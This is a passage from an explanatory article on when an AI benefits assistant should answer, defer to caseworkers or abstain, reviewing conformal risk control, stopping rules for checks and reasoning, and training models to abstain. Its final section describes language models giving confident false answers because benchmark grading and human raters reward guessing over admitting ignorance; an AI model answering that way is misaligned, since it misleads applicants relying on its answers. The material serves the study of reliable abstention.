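*Conformal* methods offer a different guarantee that also holds for any model and any score. They assume that the calibration cases (the graded cases used to set the threshold) and the next case are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption is reasonable if the office draws its calibration cases at random from the same stream of applicants that the assistant will serve, but it fails if those cases predate a change in the rules.

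In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control to models that solve each problem 16 times. They weight each attempt by a quality score, choose the answer with the most total weight, and use its share of the weight as the confidence score. To set the threshold, they count the wrong answers released at each candidate value, add one as if the next case will also go wrong, and divide by the number of cases plus one. They choose the lowest threshold at which the result is within the target.

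With a 10% target, the benefits office would get:

- threshold 0.5: (170 + 1) / 1,001 = 17.1%, too high
- threshold 0.7: (90 + 1) / 1,001 = 9.1%, acceptable

It would set the threshold at 0.7 and release 600 answers, 90 of them wrong. That is 9% of all questions but 15% of the released answers. The method guarantees only the error rate across all questions. An applicant who has just read "eligible" needs the error rate among released answers, because she wants to know how far to trust hers. That rate is the overall rate divided by coverage, so the gap between the two grows as the assistant answers less.

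The results in *Pause and Reflect* show the same gap. With a target error rate of 10%, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics. Its wrong answers made up 9.4% of all these problems, but about 17% of the ones it answered. That is still well below the 47% it would have got wrong without abstaining.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the office might have drawn, so an office with an unlucky set could exceed the target for as long as it kept the threshold. Even a system that never answers satisfies the guarantee.

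Gu and colleagues prove that abstaining raises accuracy only if right answers score above the threshold more often than wrong ones do. In the benefits office, 52% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones score above 0.8, so abstaining below that threshold raises accuracy a lot. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the difference between these two rates was small for every score Gu and colleagues tried, and abstaining improved accuracy only slightly.

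### A threshold that only looked safe

Conformal risk control requires a quantity that never increases as the threshold rises. Wrong answers as a share of all questions meet this requirement, because a higher threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. But the share of released answers that are wrong falls when a higher threshold withholds a wrong answer and rises when it withholds a right one.

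*LEC* (2025) tried to control the second share with a running total. Each right answer released subtracts the target from the total, and each wrong one adds one minus the target. With a target of 20%, four right answers and one wrong one give 4 × (−0.2) + 0.8 = 0. A total of zero or less therefore means at most 20% of the released answers are wrong. For safety, LEC requires a total of −1 or less. Among the thresholds that meet this requirement on the calibration data, it picks the one that releases the most answers.

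Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, later published a counterexample. Zhiyuan Wang is the first author of both papers. The counterexample uses an artificial score that ranks questions like this:

| Place in the confidence ranking | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | All right |
| Next 10% | All wrong |
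| Next 40% | All right |
| Bottom 40% | All wrong |

Releasing the top 60% of answers would be safe with a 20% error target, since one in six would be wrong. But LEC sets the threshold from only 25 calibration cases. Some samples contain few or no errors from the second group, so the running total stays low and the threshold extends into the bottom group. Wang and colleagues worked through all 3,276 ways 25 cases can fall into the four groups and found that, on average, 20.8% of released answers were wrong.

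The excess is small, and LEC released nothing in more than half of the samples. But under LEC's theorem, the target is met for any exchangeable data, so one exception disproves it. The proof treated the calibration cases and the next case alike, although the threshold was fitted only to the calibration cases. In tests on real questions, LEC exceeded its target in 21 of 60 settings, and in four of these by more than the variation between data splits would explain.

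The benefits assistant's accuracy falls steadily from band to band, so this problem is less likely to affect its score. The risk would be greater if the assistant confidently misread one large employer's payslips, because those errors would cluster near the top of the ranking.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, had already shown that the standard method can fail badly for quantities like this one. He measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed, and loosens the guarantee accordingly. If there are 1,000 cases, the target is 10%, and the largest such move passes five cases on average, his formula adds 0.9 percentage points to the target. Wang and colleagues argue that this allowance must be divided by coverage. At 40% coverage it would be 2.2 points, so a gate that answers few questions would get a much weaker guarantee.

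Their repair starts from a cautious threshold, the *anchor*, which the office first certifies on separate data. The anchor has a margin:

margin = coverage × (target − error rate)

The method then searches the calibration data for a lower threshold, but only within a limited number of cases past the anchor. The limit is small enough that the margin would cover the errors even if every additional answer were wrong.

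The limit can be very tight. Suppose the benefits office knew for certain that at a threshold of 0.9 its coverage was 20% and its error rate 5%. With a 10% target, the margin would be 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. With 1,000 calibration cases, the less cautious of the paper's two versions would let the search go only four cases past the anchor.

Wang and colleagues tested the repair with a 20% target. Each cell gives coverage, then the error rate among released answers.

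| Questions and model | LEC | Anchor alone | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| School science, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9%, 4.7% | 93.3%, 2.6% | 99.9%, 4.7% |
| Trivia, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| Trivia, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

On school science, the repair discarded almost no answers, because the model was accurate enough to answer everything. On trivia, it discarded well over a third of the larger model's answers and nearly all of the smaller one's. It also needs extra graded cases to certify the anchor. An older method, Learn then Test, runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold, much as the confidence bounds do. It kept more answers than the repair in 51 of the 60 settings, so an office that wants a guarantee should try Learn then Test first.

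### How the rules compare

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, compared six ways of setting a threshold on the same answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B answering questions about short passages, with a target of 15% and 100 random splits of the data:

| Rule | Average error rate | Coverage | Splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the more confident half | 16.8% | 50.0% | 79% |
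| Lowest threshold that met the target on calibration data | 16.6% | 55.8% | 67% |
| Hoeffding bound | 11.1% | 30.1% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 12.6% | 35.4% | 3% |
| LEC | 14.8% | 45.8% | 27% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 14.5% | 42.6% | 14% |

The second row is what most people would do by default, and it missed the target in two-thirds of the splits. LEC met the target on average but missed it in about a quarter of the splits. The Clopper–Pearson bound missed it in only 3%, but its coverage was about ten points lower than LEC's.

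Lin and Dong's own rule, a compromise, accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold also passes. A lucky run of correct answers further down the ranking therefore can't make up for errors near the top. They prove only that the error rate approaches the target as the number of calibration cases grows without limit. On these passage questions, averaged over two models, the rule missed the target in 26% of splits with 100 calibration cases and in 12% with 1,500.

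As printed, the rule also never lets the system answer unless several answers tie for the highest score. It requires the running total to be below about −0.85 from the first answer, but with a 15% target one right answer lowers the total by only 0.15, so no threshold can pass without such a tie. The code behind the results probably differed from the printed rule, so the last row is weaker evidence than the others.

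The number of calibration cases matters more than the number of candidate thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds how far the average loss can exceed its target when somebody chooses the best-looking of m candidates. With n calibration cases, the worst-case excess grows with √(log m / n). For a loss between 0 and 1 and 1,000 cases, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points with 100 candidates and 6.1 with 200. With 10,000 cases and 100 candidates, the limit falls to 1.8 points. The benefits office gains little by trying only five thresholds, because its worst-case excess is still 4.1 points.

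### Answer, pass to a person or decline

So far, the gate has had only two options, but the office also has caseworkers, and a second threshold can determine which cases go to them. We can set both thresholds by weighing the downsides of each option.

Suppose a caseworker checks the assistant's draft, approves it if it is right and deletes it if it is wrong. Each check costs k points of staff time. A check then earns p − k on average, because a right draft is worth one point and a deleted one is worth nothing. Comparing this with the other two options gives:

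- release the answer if p > 1 − k/L
- pass it to a caseworker if p is between k and 1 − k/L
- decline if p < k

With L = 4 and k = 0.4, the assistant releases answers with confidence above 0.9, forwards those between 0.4 and 0.9, and declines the rest. The table shows the value of each option for the 200 cases in each band.

| Confidence score | Release | Caseworker checks | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
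| 0.9 and above | **150** | 110 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | **90** | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −50 | **70** | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −200 | **40** | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | −500 | −20 | **0** |

The best choices earn 350 points, compared with 200 for a single threshold, but caseworkers have to check 600 of the 1,000 cases. If they have time for only 200, they should check the band from 0.7 to 0.8. Checking that band earns 70 points more than the better of releasing or withholding without a check, compared with 40 for each neighbouring band. In general, checking helps most close to the single threshold, where releasing and withholding earn nearly the same.

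This assumes that caseworkers catch every error. Gosciak and colleagues found that a chatbot's wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate on easy questions, so checks would help less in practice. A caseworker who worked from the file without seeing the draft would be slower but harder to mislead.

An office could also pass difficult cases to a stronger model, but its guarantee would not cover that model's answers. Wang and colleagues simulated this with common-sense questions. The smaller model kept about two-thirds of the questions and got 8% of those wrong, within its 20% target. With the larger model answering the rest, the overall error rate was 16%, which was also under 20%, but the method did not guarantee this.

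Two thresholds are also useful when the answer is yes or no and one mistake is worse than the other. Charoenphakdee and colleagues write Chow's rule for this case using a single probability, which here is the applicant's probability of being eligible. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the assistant answers "eligible" above 0.8 and "not eligible" below 0.2, and withholds in between. If the office decides that a wrong "not eligible" should lose nine points instead of four, the lower threshold moves to 0.1 and the upper one stays at 0.8.

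### Unknown costs, different users and new applicants

The office doesn't need an exact value for L. A band is worth releasing as long as L is lower than the band's number of right answers for each wrong one. That ratio is 5.7 in the band from 0.8 to 0.9 and 3 in the band below it, so 0.8 is the best threshold for any L between 3 and 5.7. Managers who can't put a number on L can usually say whether they would withhold three right answers to stop one wrong one, and whether they would withhold six. If they would withhold three but not six, the threshold is 0.8.

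Guan and colleagues set thresholds without specifying how bad each outcome is. For a yes-or-no classifier, they cap the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that it may reject, then choose two thresholds on the score to meet both caps. They compared this with an older method that capped only the total share rejected and treated both kinds of error as equally bad. In one data set, 335 of 4,177 cases were positive. With a total cap of 30%, the older method rejected 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives. With separate caps of 30%, the new method rejected 28% of the positives and 29% of the negatives.

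These were small data sets and simple classifiers, but a benefits office could easily have the same problem. If few applicants are eligible, the system could withhold answers from most of the eligible ones and still stay within an overall limit on withheld answers.

When users face different stakes, a single threshold serves some of them badly. Suppose half of the assistant's users are only curious, so L = 1, and the other half will decide whether to apply based on its answer, so L = 9. The average is 5, which gives a single threshold of 0.8 and a total of 160 points per 1,000 cases. Separate thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 would earn 280. To use them, the assistant would have to ask people why they want to know, and treat anyone who doesn't say as a high-stakes user.

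A change in the population can invalidate any of these calculations. Suppose that, of the 400 test answers released, 15 of the 300 given to employees were wrong (5%), as were 25 of the 100 given to self-employed people (25%). The overall error rate is 10%. If a factory closes and self-employed people come to receive half of the released answers, the overall rate rises to 15%, even though the assistant and its threshold haven't changed.

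If the office knows the new mix, it can weight the old cases to match it. It would count each self-employed case twice and each employee's case as two-thirds of a case, which gives 60 wrong in 400, or 15%. Aldirawi and colleagues use this method, called *importance weighting*, to extend their guarantees to a changed population. The 15% estimate is less certain than one from 400 equally weighted cases, because half of the weight comes from only 100 cases.

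Weighting also works only if self-employed applicants are no harder to assess than before. If a new law changes which expenses they can deduct, the old cases were graded under outdated rules, and weighting can't correct those grades. Caseworkers would have to grade new cases before the office could reset the threshold. Until then, the office could send self-employed applicants to a caseworker and keep the old threshold for everyone else.

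## Deciding when to stop checking

The gate withheld "eligible" for the mother of two at a score of 0.74, although the assistant could still have looked her up in the population register. A threshold doesn't determine whether the assistant should have checked the register. Each further check takes time and some can't change the outcome, so the assistant also needs a rule for when to stop checking.

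### Satisficing and bounded optimality

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that there was no evidence that people do, or even can do, these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that people set an *aspiration level* that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and take the first option that reaches it, a strategy known as *satisficing*. For example, a man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and, as offers arrive one at a time, accept the first that is high enough. Simon's name for the wider idea, "bounded rationality", first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International.

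Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them in each of two positions. A satisficer also never has to estimate what it would take to get more information.

A satisficing assistant would keep checking until the score passed 0.8 and then release the answer. If the score never passed 0.8, Simon's account would let the assistant either search more widely or lower its aspiration level, which here is the 0.8 threshold. The assistant can search more widely by trying another register, but it should not lower the threshold, because 0.8 reflects the harm of a wrong answer. If the threshold fell whenever a case proved difficult, the assistant would release its least reliable answers.

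Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, weighs the benefit of further computation against the harm of delay. In his example, a computer in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient has some condition, to decide whether to give a costly treatment. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. Suppose the answer is worth 0.5 after one minute, 0.8 after two and 0.9 after three, and the discount factors are 1, 0.9 and 0.7. The products are 0.50, 0.72 and 0.63, so the computer should stop after two minutes, even though a third would improve the estimate.

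If the patient's oxygen runs low, the discount gets steeper and a rougher, faster method becomes the better choice. If her blood pressure collapses, a stored default rule that needs almost no computation may be better than either method. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) similarly applies a discount factor to the reward an AI coding agent gets for a right answer, once for each test the agent runs before it commits to that answer.

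Finding the best moment to stop also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this is often harder than the original problem. They therefore judge the program instead of the single decision. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it has the highest expected value, over the situations it will meet, of all the programs a given machine can run. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but runs out of time is not bounded-optimal.

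Their main illustration is a mail sorter that reads the address on each letter and sends it to a bin. The sorter may also reject a letter, but it has to do one or the other before the next letter arrives, or the machine jams. When each unit of time has a fixed cost, they prove that the best program runs the one procedure with the highest value of

quality − cost per minute × minutes

Suppose the benefits office can choose among three procedures. Reading the file earns 0.20 points per case, as it did at a threshold of 0.8. The other figures are new and hypothetical.

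| Procedure | Points per case | Minutes | Net at 0.01 a minute | Net at 0.1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 | **0.10** |
| Read the file and query the register | 0.32 | 3 | **0.29** | 0.02 |
| Full review | 0.40 | 20 | 0.20 | −1.60 |

On a quiet day the office should query the register for every applicant, and on a very busy day it should only read the files. Some applicants would do better with a full review, but working out which ones would also take time.

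### "Undetermined" under a budget

Every chess position is in fact won, lost or drawn, but Simon notes that a player sorts positions into categories such as "clearly won", "clearly lost" and "won or drawn". "Won or drawn" reflects how far the player has looked, and a stronger player might recognise the same position as a win.

In a system with a limited budget, "undetermined" means "not settled within this budget". A faster computer can change the status even if the facts of the case stay the same. The assistant should therefore store the budget with the status, for example "undetermined after one register lookup, 3 March". A caseworker who opens the file in April can then see what the assistant has already tried.

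### When another check is worth running

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the standard definition of the *value of computation*. It is the expected improvement in the decision from running a computation and then continuing as well as possible, minus the cost of all the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the system should stop and act. A simpler version looks only one check ahead:

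run the check if (expected value after it) − (value now) > cost of the check

The 0.8 threshold is based on a scoring rule in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and withholding earns nothing. If the mother's score is rounded up to 0.75, releasing "eligible" now would earn an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points. That is worse than zero, so the assistant would withhold it.

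A register lookup carries a penalty of 0.05 points. With probability 0.6, it shows an address for her in the district, and the score rises to 0.95. Otherwise the score falls only to 0.45, because the register is often out of date. The average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75, the same as her starting score. If the office expected a check to raise the score on average, the score should already have been higher.

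- At 0.95, the assistant releases the answer, which is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75.
- At 0.45, it withholds the answer, which is worth 0.

The expected value after the lookup is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Subtracting the 0.05 penalty for the lookup leaves a net gain of 0.40, so the assistant should run it.

Now suppose the lookup fails and the score is 0.45. The assistant could search the office's old letters for her address, which would also reduce the payoff by 0.05 and would have a one-in-ten chance of raising the score to 0.85. Releasing the answer at 0.85 is worth 0.25, so the expected gain from the search is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. This is half the 0.05 reduction, so the assistant should stop checking and withhold the answer.

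A check has value only if it could change what the assistant does. One that could raise the mother's score from 0.75 to at most 0.79 would be worth nothing, however little effort it took. A check can also be worthwhile when the score is already above the threshold. The lookup in this example succeeds for 76% of eligible applicants and 12% of ineligible ones. For an applicant who already scores 0.85, the satisficing assistant would release the answer at once, which is worth 0.25. Looking her up first is worth 0.57, or 0.52 after deducting for the lookup itself, because a failed lookup gives the assistant a chance to withhold a wrong answer.

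Looking one check ahead can also make the assistant stop too early. Suppose one check would raise a score of 0.60 to 0.76 with probability 0.6, and otherwise lower it to 0.36. The assistant would withhold at either score, so the check appears worthless. But from 0.76, a second check might reach 0.95 two times in three, which would make it worth 0.45 after subtracting the penalty for running it. Including this second check makes the first worth 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) notes that researchers have long distinguished this value of later computations from the one-step value. One-step estimates still work fairly well in practice. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) cites work in which planners using them beat planners that did not weigh the value of their computations at all.

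### Longer reasoning as a check

A language model can spend more computation by reasoning for longer, without consulting anything new. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) measured how longer reasoning affects a system that may abstain. It tested two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME24, a hard mathematics competition. Reasoning budgets ran from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. If a model started to end its reasoning early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the budget they forced it to answer. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens and set the thresholds for answering at 0, 0.5 and 0.95.

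With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered everything, and accuracy rose steadily with the reasoning budget. With a higher threshold, a larger budget produced more answers, but the share that were right sometimes fell. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the budget, so more of them passed the threshold, but some wrong answers passed too. The lower share of right answers therefore doesn't mean that longer reasoning made the models worse. s1-32B separated right answers from wrong ones less well than R1-32B did.

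Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on the penalty. Jurayj and colleagues scored the models with penalties of 0, 1 and 20 points for a wrong answer. To see why this matters, suppose a short budget gives three answers, all right, and a long one gives 15 answers, 13 of them right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 |
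| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | −27 |

In the study, R1-32B and s1-32B improved about equally with more computation when wrong answers carried no penalty. With a penalty of 1 and a confidence threshold of 0.95, R1-32B did much better than s1-32B at large budgets, a difference that ordinary accuracy scores did not show. The study covers only 30 problems and two models that are now old. Its scoring also doesn't penalize computation, so it can't show when a model should have stopped.

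More reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten methods for cutting reasoning short, using five models and eight benchmarks. They looked at cases where a model would have answered correctly at one point in its reasoning, and measured how often it was wrong when they stopped it later. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the later answer was wrong 10 to 17% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 10% on competition mathematics. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since the models choose their words partly at random, but in a test with random stopping points there were more reversals than chance would explain.

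This violates the stopping rule's assumption that the assistant interprets the result of a check correctly. If it does, then aside from the time and money the check takes, checking can't lower the expected value of the decision, because the assistant can always ignore the result. An assistant that abandons a right answer after more reasoning has misinterpreted the result. The office should therefore measure how longer reasoning affects answers on its own test cases before paying for it.

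Choosing when to stop is still difficult. The model gpt-oss-20b got 82% of mathematics and science questions right when it finished its reasoning. Stopping on each question at the smallest of twelve reasoning budgets that gave a right answer would have raised this to 89%. Finding that budget requires the answer key and gives the model up to twelve tries, so part of the gain is luck. None of the ten methods was best across all the models and tasks, and several used up part of their savings deciding whether to stop.

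### Questions with no answer

Reasoning longer about three payslips can't show where the mother lives. A model should notice this quickly and stop, but reasoning models often keep going. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested people and models on questions with and without the information needed to answer them. The 83 people in the analysis spent about the same time on both kinds. Four reasoning models averaged 1,261 tokens on the unanswerable questions and 1,055 on the answerable ones. Yet the models first mentioned that something was missing within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning.

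The researchers then trained the models with a reward that subtracts points for reasoning after the model identifies the gap. If a model identifies the gap at sentence 10 and stops at sentence 40, three-quarters of its reasoning counts as waste. The trained models reasoned 44% less and abstained more often when they should have, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points. A plain penalty on length reduced reasoning further but lowered accuracy by nine points. The largest model had eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

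*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop a model's reasoning from outside, without training the model. The researchers compiled 102 expressions that reasoning models use when information is missing, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, the system divides the number of these expressions by the length of the reasoning so far, and it stops the model if the ratio exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the researchers ran each model on answerable school mathematics problems and recorded the highest ratio reached on each one. If the limit is set so that 95% of those problems stay under it, the system should wrongly stop about 5% of similar problems. To set its own limit, the office would need no examples of unanswerable questions, which are hard to collect because people leave out information in so many ways.

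They compared this rule with a simple cap on length, averaging over twelve models and four sets of mathematics questions:

| Question set | Answerable, stopped by length cap | Answerable, stopped by wording | Unanswerable, stopped by length cap | Unanswerable, stopped by wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 4.5% | 5.4% | 32.2% | 70.9% |
| UMWP | 0.6% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 48.7% |
| MiP | 20.7% | 3.2% | 61.5% | 73.4% |
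| MMLU mathematics | 12.9% | 2.6% | 39.9% | 75.3% |

Without intervention, the models abstained on fewer than 9% of the unanswerable questions in every set. The wording rule also cut the number of tokens they used on these questions by between 41 and 70%. It can't catch a model that never expresses doubt, and it misses answers that end before the first check at 250 tokens.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues found that a method from this work kept accuracy high but saved few tokens. Their benchmarks consist mostly of questions that have an answer, and a method built to stop on unanswerable questions should rarely stop on those, so the small savings count less against the method than they appear to.

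*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead stops when the model is likely to fail. After every token, a probe with only about 10,000 parameters uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. If this probability falls below the value of abstaining, the system stops without answering. Phi-3, a small older model, got 16% of a set of olympiad problems right when it answered all of them. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, Phi-3 got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain before the model began answering.

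With a penalty of 4, this rule stops whenever the chance of success is below 0.8, so it would have stopped at 0.75 in the mother's case, even though the worked example shows that one more check was worth 0.40 to her. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this "option value of waiting", because a doubtful line of reasoning may recover and the system can still abstain later if it doesn't. They prove that their rule is the best possible only for a model that already reasons as well as it can, and such a model's chance of success would not move up and down as it reasons. An office should treat the rule as a quick way to save computation and set its limit well below the threshold for release.

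Other work varies the token budget for each question. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a break-even rate, which is the gain in accuracy divided by the extra tokens used. If accuracy on one type of question is 0.70 with 2,000 tokens and 0.76 with 8,000, the extra 6,000 tokens add 0.06, or 0.01 per thousand. The longer budget is worthwhile only if saving a thousand tokens matters less than gaining 0.01 in accuracy. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to stop once its answer no longer changes, which beat a fixed cap of 4,096 tokens by seven percentage points while using 7% fewer tokens. But a settled answer can still be wrong, as with the payslip that the assistant misreads every time.

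### Stopping does not show that the answer is no

Under the stopping rule, the assistant withholds "eligible" after the failed lookup. The rule doesn't justify reporting "not eligible", which is a separate answer with its own chance of being right. At a score of 0.45, that chance is 0.55, so reporting "not eligible" would lose 1.25 points on average (0.55 − 0.45 × 4 = −1.25), and saving computation doesn't justify that loss.

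A failed search does support "no" if it would almost certainly have succeeded had the answer been yes. Suppose the register listed 95% of eligible applicants instead of 76%. A failed lookup would then cut the mother's score from 0.75 to about 0.15, so "not eligible" would be right about 85% of the time and the assistant could give that answer at the usual threshold. The answer would be justified because the register is so complete. If the assistant had run out of budget before querying the register, it would have learned nothing about her address.

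This conclusion doesn't appear in the theory's own texts either. Simon's house seller who gets no acceptable offer looks for other buyers or lowers his price rather than inferring that no buyer exists. Horvitz's default rule is for acting when there is no time to work out the diagnosis.

### The cost of estimating what a check is worth

Critics can object that the stopping rule needs numbers the office doesn't have. Somebody has to estimate how likely each check is to change the score, and making that estimate also takes time. Deciding how long to spend on it would require another estimate, and so on without end. Horvitz saw this problem and answered that designers have to set a fixed limit on such reasoning, based on experience.

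The office can also do the calculation once, in advance. At the lookup's success rates in the test cases, 76% and 12%, it is worth doing for any "eligible" draft that scores between 0.43 and 0.92, counting only the chance to release "eligible". The assistant then compares each score with two fixed numbers, which takes almost no time. Russell and Subramanian recommend this shift from finding the best decision for each case to finding a good program for all of them.

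The estimates can be rough. If the register listed only 60% of eligible applicants, the lookup would still gain 0.33 points for the mother, far more than the 0.05 it loses. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that crude estimates of a measurement's value often suffice and save a lot of computation with little effect on the final result. Precision matters only when the gain is close to the loss, and then a mistake in either direction makes little difference.

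### Who gets dropped

The more serious objection is that a stopping rule consistently drops the same kinds of people. A clerk with one employer needs one check, while a freelance translator with six clients might need five. If the budget covers two checks, the assistant will settle the clerk's case and leave the translator's undetermined. Bounded optimality allows this because it maximises the average over all cases. If 3% of applicants are freelancers, a program can fail all of them and still be the best program for the machine. Davidov and colleagues share Jülich's concern about uneven abstention.

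Using the same cap for every question causes part of the damage. Xie and colleagues set their length cap using school problems, and it wrongly stopped 21% and 13% of the answerable questions in the two sets that needed longer reasoning. Their wording rule wrongly stopped about 3% in each. A budget that depends on whether the reasoning is making progress is therefore fairer to difficult questions than a flat limit.

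Whether to keep checking also depends on the penalty for withholding. The example so far has given withholding no penalty, although the applicant has to wait for her money. Suppose the penalty is half a point, as in one of the earlier threshold calculations. Finding the mother's address in the old letters would then improve the outcome from −0.5 to 0.25, a gain of 0.75. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the search has an expected gain of 0.075, which is more than the 0.05 deducted for searching. The assistant should now run the check that it skipped before.

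Even this won't help an applicant like the woman in the shelter, whose circumstances no available check can confirm. Every automatic check has a low value in her case, so the assistant is right to stop early. The office has to reserve some caseworker time for cases like hers, because a rule that assigns caseworkers wherever the expected gain per minute is highest may never reach them.

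## Teaching the model itself to abstain

So far, the benefits assistant's language model has drafted an answer to every question, and a separate gate has decided whether to release it. The office could instead leave that decision to the model, either by describing the rule in the prompt or by training the model to follow it. The assistant would then need no scoring step, and a model that has just read the file of the mother of two could reply that her proof of address is missing. But the office can raise a gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in a minute, while changing what the model learned in training requires training it again. Developers also usually train and test models in ways that tend to reward guessing, which makes abstention harder to teach.

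### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident false answers to next-word prediction and to tests that count only right answers. They first made this argument in a paper that OpenAI published in September 2025. For the paper's opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

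During *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one from the others. The paper proves that if a model's output matches the statistics of its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

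Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge that training by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, more than abstaining, so the best strategy is to answer every question. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale, on which admitting ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

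Under this grading, the benefits assistant scores 690 on the 1,000 test cases without a gate and 360 with a threshold of 0.8. A developer who compared the two versions by accuracy would choose the ungated one, even though it gives 310 wrong answers.

### Confidence targets

The paper's remedy is to state a *confidence target*, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses

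t / (1 − t)

This is the office's cost formula solved for the penalty. It gives a penalty of 1 for a target of 0.5, 4 for 0.8, and 9 for 0.9. The paper prints 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A target of zero gives no penalty, which is ordinary grading.

Older tests have also penalised wrong answers, but most didn't state the penalty. A model that abstains often then scores best under one hidden penalty and one that abstains rarely scores best under another, so developers can't agree on which is better. If the instructions state a confidence target, a single model can do best at every target by adjusting when it answers. Testers can ask the same questions at several targets and check how the model's accuracy and error rate change. The paper calls the right pattern of changes *behavioral calibration*.

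Kalai and his co-authors want these penalties for wrong answers in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. If only special hallucination tests used them, a model that abstained when unsure would score higher on those few tests but lower on all the others.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* said that the diagnosis was not new, but the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem was. Other writers doubt that new scoring would be enough. Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. They can therefore rate an invented answer higher than an admission of ignorance, regardless of how benchmarks are scored.

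Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, calls benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient". In his account, leaderboards mainly affect which models companies release. They affect training only when a benchmark doubles as training data, and they don't change how much harm a wrong answer does in a hospital or a benefits office.

Papers also disagree about whether models can ever stop hallucinating, though their claims are compatible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The proof compares a model with a function that gives the true output for every input. The OpenAI paper's counterexample is a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program avoids errors only because an abstention doesn't count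 as one.

The scoring rule is also crude, as Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge. It treats all wrong answers as equally bad and gives no credit for asking a question. Asking the mother of two for her lease would be the most useful reply, but it would earn the same zero as "I don't know".

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

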